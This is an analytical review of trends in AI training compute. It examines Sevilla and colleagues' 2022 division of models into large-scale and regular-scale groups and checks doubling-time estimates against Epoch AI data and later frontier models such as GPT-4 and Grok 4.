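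The straight line scored 1,352, the hyperbolic curve 1,355, the kinked line 1,358 and the broken line 1,361. When the researchers repeated the comparison on random resamples, the kinked line scored better than the straight one 42% of the time and the broken line 46% of the time. Their best estimate for the date of the kink was December 2018, but the 90% interval ran from November 2013 to October 2023, most of the period they were studying. They concluded that no alternative was robustly better than the straight line and that they could not rule out an acceleration.

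One of their other results does point towards acceleration. For models published from 2010 to June 2020, compute grew only 3.2 times a year (90% interval 2.7 to 3.8), doubling about every seven months. This is slower than the 2022 paper's estimate for the whole period, so later models must have steepened the trend. Growth may really have sped up, or the selection of recent models may have favoured large ones, since Sevilla et al. 2022 chose all models from 2020 onward by judgment.

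Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, updated in September 2025, gives growth since 2010 as 4.4 times a year, or a doubling roughly every six months. The more detailed page on this trend has the same headline figure, but its results table gives 4.7 times a year (90% interval 4.3 to 5.2), from a fit to 428 models. The headline figure probably comes from an earlier version of the fit. The difference matters little, since the two rates correspond to doubling times of 5.6 and 5.4 months.

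The interval around 4.7 is probably too narrow. Epoch AI calculated it from the regression's standard errors, and simple versions of these treat every model as independent. But the list includes three variants of Nvidia's NVLM, published on the same day at 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP each, and several models built on Google's PaLM whose compute figures mostly repeat PaLM's. The increase from 4.1 to 4.7 may also be partly due to the newer rule that counts expensive models as notable.

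The latest model in that fit dates from September 2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, covers training compute only for frontier language models, so it has no newer figure for notable models as a whole.

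## How the largest models from 2015–2016 were separated from the main trend

From late 2015, a few models used so much more compute than the rest that Sevilla and colleagues treated them as a separate group, the large-scale models. The group begins with AlphaGo Fan, the version of DeepMind's Go program that beat the European champion in October 2015, and later includes AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. Sevilla and colleagues argue that large companies had begun to pay for training runs far above the earlier trend. Training compute for the other models, which they call regular-scale, kept doubling about every six months.

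The paper is inconsistent about the size of the compute gap between large-scale and regular-scale models. The abstract gives 10 to 100 times, the results section about 100 times, and the conclusion 100 to 1,000 times. This may be partly because the gap shrank. In one set of fits, the regular-scale line rises from 3 × 10^18 FLOP in 2016 to 10^22 in early 2022, while the large-scale line rises from 3 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^23, so the gap shrinks from 1,000 times to 60 times.

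Sevilla and colleagues write in the conclusion that they are not confident in the split. In their summary for general readers, they list the three eras among the paper's "more speculative contributions".

### Drawing the line at 0.76

Sevilla and colleagues first marked the models that seemed to stand apart on the chart, then looked for a numerical rule that would select the same models. The rule uses the same Z-score they used to exclude low-compute models, and classes a model from the later period as large-scale if its Z-score is at least 0.76.

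Suppose the mean log compute is 20 (10^20 FLOP) and the standard deviation is 1.5 OOMs. The cutoff is then 10^(20 + 0.76 × 1.5), or about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, 14 times the compute of a typical model.

Sevilla and colleagues chose the rule's threshold to match the models they had already picked by eye. Other researchers can use the rule to reproduce that selection, but it isn't independent evidence that the models form two groups.

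Sevilla et al. 2022 found that from 2016 to 2022, compute doubled every 5.9 months across 60 regular-scale models (95% interval 4.4 to 7.9) and every 10.7 months across 19 large-scale models (7.9 to 25.6). Compute therefore multiplied by about 4.1 each year in the first group and 2.2 in the second. The intervals meet only at 7.9 months, so compute probably did grow more slowly for the largest models, but their rate is very uncertain. Another table uses 16 large-scale models and gives a doubling time of 9.9 months. If both trends had continued, the regular-scale models would have caught up with the large-scale models before 2030.

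### Models that set records

Sevilla and colleagues also extended their trend fits for record-setting models past 2016. Fitting trends to records requires no cutoff, but a single extreme model can distort the result, so they caution against this method.

Two models from 2017 distort the trend in record compute. AlphaGo Master, from January, used about 22 times as much compute as any earlier model in the dataset, and AlphaGo Zero, from October, used twice as much as AlphaGo Master. By the dataset's estimates, no model passed AlphaGo Zero for almost four years. With both included, the seven records from 2016 to 2022 give a doubling time of 8.5 months in the paper's table, though the text gives one year. Without them, the doubling time is 7.5 months and the line fits much better (R² of 0.93 instead of 0.66). The number of records rises from seven to nine, because removing the two models lets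 four later ones count as records. The printed interval for this fit, 6.1 to 7.1 months, must contain a misprint, since its upper end is below the estimate. The printed range for the slope corresponds to roughly 6 to 12 months.

The records also show a jump in training compute. The line for 2009 to 2016 ends at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and the next line starts at 4 × 10^21, or at 10^21 without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The jump wasn't limited to game-playing systems. Google's translation system and its Neural Architecture Search, both from 2016, used about 7 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^21 FLOP, hundreds of times the regular-scale trend for that year. Some companies clearly started to train much larger models around 2016, but it is less clear that these models formed a lasting group with its own growth rate.

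### Money, and why growth might have slowed

Sevilla and colleagues' main argument for a separate category is that companies suddenly spent much more. They cite outside estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019, and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. They suggest that publicity might have justified the cost of the two game-playing systems, and that OpenAI could recover GPT-3's cost by charging for access. They concede that without inside knowledge they can't tell whether such projects were a different kind of investment or continued an existing trend.

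These cost estimates are too rough to settle the matter. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 used similar amounts of compute, yet the estimate for AlphaGo Zero is more than seven times the one for GPT-3. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) assumes that the computing power a dollar buys grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which would explain a factor of only about 2.3.

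Cottier and colleagues applied one method to 41 large models, adding the cost of energy to the value that the hardware lost during training. They estimate that costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Their method puts GPT-4 at $40 million, so the $35 million figure for AlphaGo Zero is probably not comparable. Their data start in October 2015, which they take from the 2022 paper as the start of the large-scale era, so they can show that spending rose afterwards but not that it jumped then.

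Sevilla and colleagues suggest several reasons why the largest models grew more slowly after the jump, besides the possibility that companies had stopped publishing their largest systems:

- **Chip shortages.** Demand from people working from home, severe weather and trade disputes made chips scarce from 2020 to 2022. In Germany and Austria, some graphics cards sold for up to three times the recommended price in 2021.
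- **Engineering.** Developers have to divide a very large model among many chips, which takes specialised staff. Mistakes are also expensive. OpenAI discovered too late that a bug had left some benchmark questions in GPT-3's training data, and could not afford to train it again.
- **Budgets.** One estimate put the cloud computing cost of Google's T5 language model project at $10 million. Even a large company may hesitate to multiply such a sum every year.

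The shortage came too late to explain why no model had clearly passed AlphaGo Zero by early 2020. Engineering and budgets fit the timing better, but Sevilla and colleagues did not test any of these explanations.

### Reconciling OpenAI's trend with Lyzhov's

The split could explain why OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months up to 2018, while Alex Lyzhov found one of more than two years after that. OpenAI's trend line started with ordinary models such as AlexNet and ended with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, so it combined steady growth with a one-time jump. Lyzhov compared the largest models of 2017 with those of 2020, after the jump, and found almost no growth.

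Sevilla and colleagues tested this by splitting their data at AlphaZero (December 2017). The table gives doubling times in months, with the number of models in brackets.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to AlphaZero | 3.7 (31) | 4.5 (24) | 3.0 (7, from late 2015) |
| AlphaZero to February 2022 | 4.5 (62) | 4.2 (47) | 8.7 (15) |

Without the largest models, the doubling time hardly changes between the two periods. One could also read the same data as a single trend that slowed slightly after 2017. Sevilla and colleagues prefer two trends because, they say, a separate large-scale trend better predicts what happened after 2017, whereas Lyzhov had found that the single trend broke down. They also believe that a sharp change in funding explains the largest models.

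The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because Sevilla et al. already had the data from after 2017 when they drew the large-scale line. The second depends on the cost estimates. A better argument is that when the large-scale models are included, compute drops twentyfold between the lines for the two periods, which a slowdown alone would not cause. Excluding them reduces the drop to about fivefold. The remaining drop may be because the dataset includes more small models from recent years.

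### One group or two?

Soon after the preprint appeared, a forum commenter objected that the large-scale category looked like a few of the most expensive models from each year with a new label. The commenter asked why the category excluded Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch, all large language models, and suspected that a slightly different sample could lead to very different conclusions.

Sevilla replied that the suspicion was reasonable but defended the split, arguing that companies had abruptly raised their budgets for some flagship models around 2016. He admitted that the selection was partly intuition and partly convenience, and named 13 models that could reasonably go on either side, including Turing NLG, GShard and Switch. He also agreed that the paper should have shown what happens with other cutoffs. The March revision added that test:

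| Cutoff | Large-scale models (of 83) | Large-scale doubling time | Regular-scale doubling time | Share above cutoff | Share in a single bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months | 24% | 22% |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months | 31% | 27% |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months | 39% | 29% |

Sevilla and colleagues conclude that the differences are small. The doubling times are stable, but this does not show that there are two groups. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, show why. If log compute followed a single bell curve, 22% of models would still have Z-scores above 0.76, close to the 24% that the paper's cutoff selected.

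The hundredfold gap between the groups is not evidence that they are separate, because splitting a single bell curve could also produce it. If publication dates are spread evenly, the slope and R² for models after AlphaZero imply that individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of about 1.3 orders of magnitude. Cutting a bell curve of that width at 0.76 standard deviations above its mean gives two groups whose averages differ by about 2.2 orders of magnitude, close to the gap in the paper. This calculation doesn't rule out two groups, because the scatter includes the large models, and a separate group of large models would widen it.

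Lowering the cutoff from 0.76 to 0.54 moves 12 models across it, about twice as many as a single bell curve would put between those values. If the two groups were distinct, there would ideally be few models near the cutoff.

The different growth rates are better evidence of two separate groups, since splitting a single group with a constant spread should give two parallel trend lines. But the lines would also converge if smaller projects were catching up within a single group, and two exceptional AlphaGo models near the start of the period would make later growth among the largest models look slow. Sevilla and colleagues could have compared one-group and two-group statistical models, but they report no such test.

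### From large-scale to frontier models

By late 2023, more data was available on the largest models. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) kept only the models in Epoch AI's data that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A trend with a slowdown fitted these models far better than a straight line, with a BIC difference of 32 (Lohn counts 5 to 10 as strong evidence). Lohn took this as a sign that companies were becoming reluctant to spend more, though he allowed that compute for models in general might be growing more smoothly.

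In 2024, Epoch AI dropped the Z-score rule and began to study frontier models, defined as those in the top 10 by training compute when they were released. Its researchers wanted a simpler definition that was less sensitive to outliers and better matched their idea of a leading model. Under the new definition, the training compute of frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. Under the old definition, the same data give a factor of 3.7. Using the top 5 or the top 20 instead makes little difference.

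The new definition may make growth look faster. In 2010, the database held so few models that a fairly ordinary one could enter the top ten. By 2024, a model had to outrank hundreds of others. The frontier therefore became more selective over time, which would make its trend steeper than the growth of 4.1 times a year for notable models as a whole.

Epoch AI also found strong evidence of a slowdown at the frontier. When it excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, a line with a change of slope scored better than a straight line in every resample. Its best estimate for the change was January 2018, with growth of 4.2 times a year afterwards (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). Including the two AlphaGo models lowers the estimate of later growth to 3.3 times a year, or raises it to 4.4 if the line may also drop to a new level. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers in the early 2010s were using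 far less computing power than was available, so they could scale up quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, when they began to need large dedicated clusters.

This account is close to the single-trend reading that Sevilla and colleagues rejected. In it, a single frontier rose quickly and then more slowly, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as exceptions. Even the slower annual growth factor is almost twice the 2.2 that the 2022 paper gave for large-scale models.

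Growth has been faster in recent years. On its dashboard, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. Most of the frontier growth since 2018 has come from using more chips and training for longer. In Epoch AI's breakdown, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53, and the speed of each chip by 1.41.

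Epoch AI's database still uses the term "large-scale", but now applies it to any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, whatever its date. AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 still qualify, but Google's 2016 translation system does not, even though its training compute was hundreds of times above the trend at the time.

### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Models released after the paper provide a simple test of the slower large-scale trend. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in late May 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The table projects training compute from this figure using two doubling times from the paper, a rounded 10 months for large-scale models and 5.6 months for all models since 2010. The last column gives Epoch AI's estimates, except for Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary.

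| Model | Release | 10-month doubling (FLOP) | 5.6-month doubling (FLOP) | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 6 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

The faster rate gives estimates within a factor of two in every case. The slower rate gives estimates about 7 times too low for GPT-4 and about 25 times too low for Grok 4. Even a doubling time of 7.9 months, the fast end of the paper's interval for large-scale models, gives only 7 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 4. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months gives 8 × 10^28 FLOP, which is too high by an even larger factor.

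Errors in the estimates are unlikely to change the result. Epoch AI warns that its figures for Grok 4 rely on vague public statements by xAI, its developer, but the true value would have to be 25 times lower to match the 10-month trend. Companies also kept raising their budgets, although Lohn had suspected they would stop. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, roughly 12 times Cottier and colleagues' figure for GPT-4.

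The choice of models matters more, because all four were among the largest of their time. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Grok 3, took an estimated 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about a fifth of what the faster rate predicts. From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, OpenAI's compute doubled about every seven months, which is slower than the industry's records but still much faster than the 10-month trend.

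The two groups also did not converge. In early 2022, the trend line for record-setting models was about 100 times higher than the line for regular-scale models. Extending the regular-scale line to March 2023 gives about 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and GPT-4 used more than 400 times that amount.
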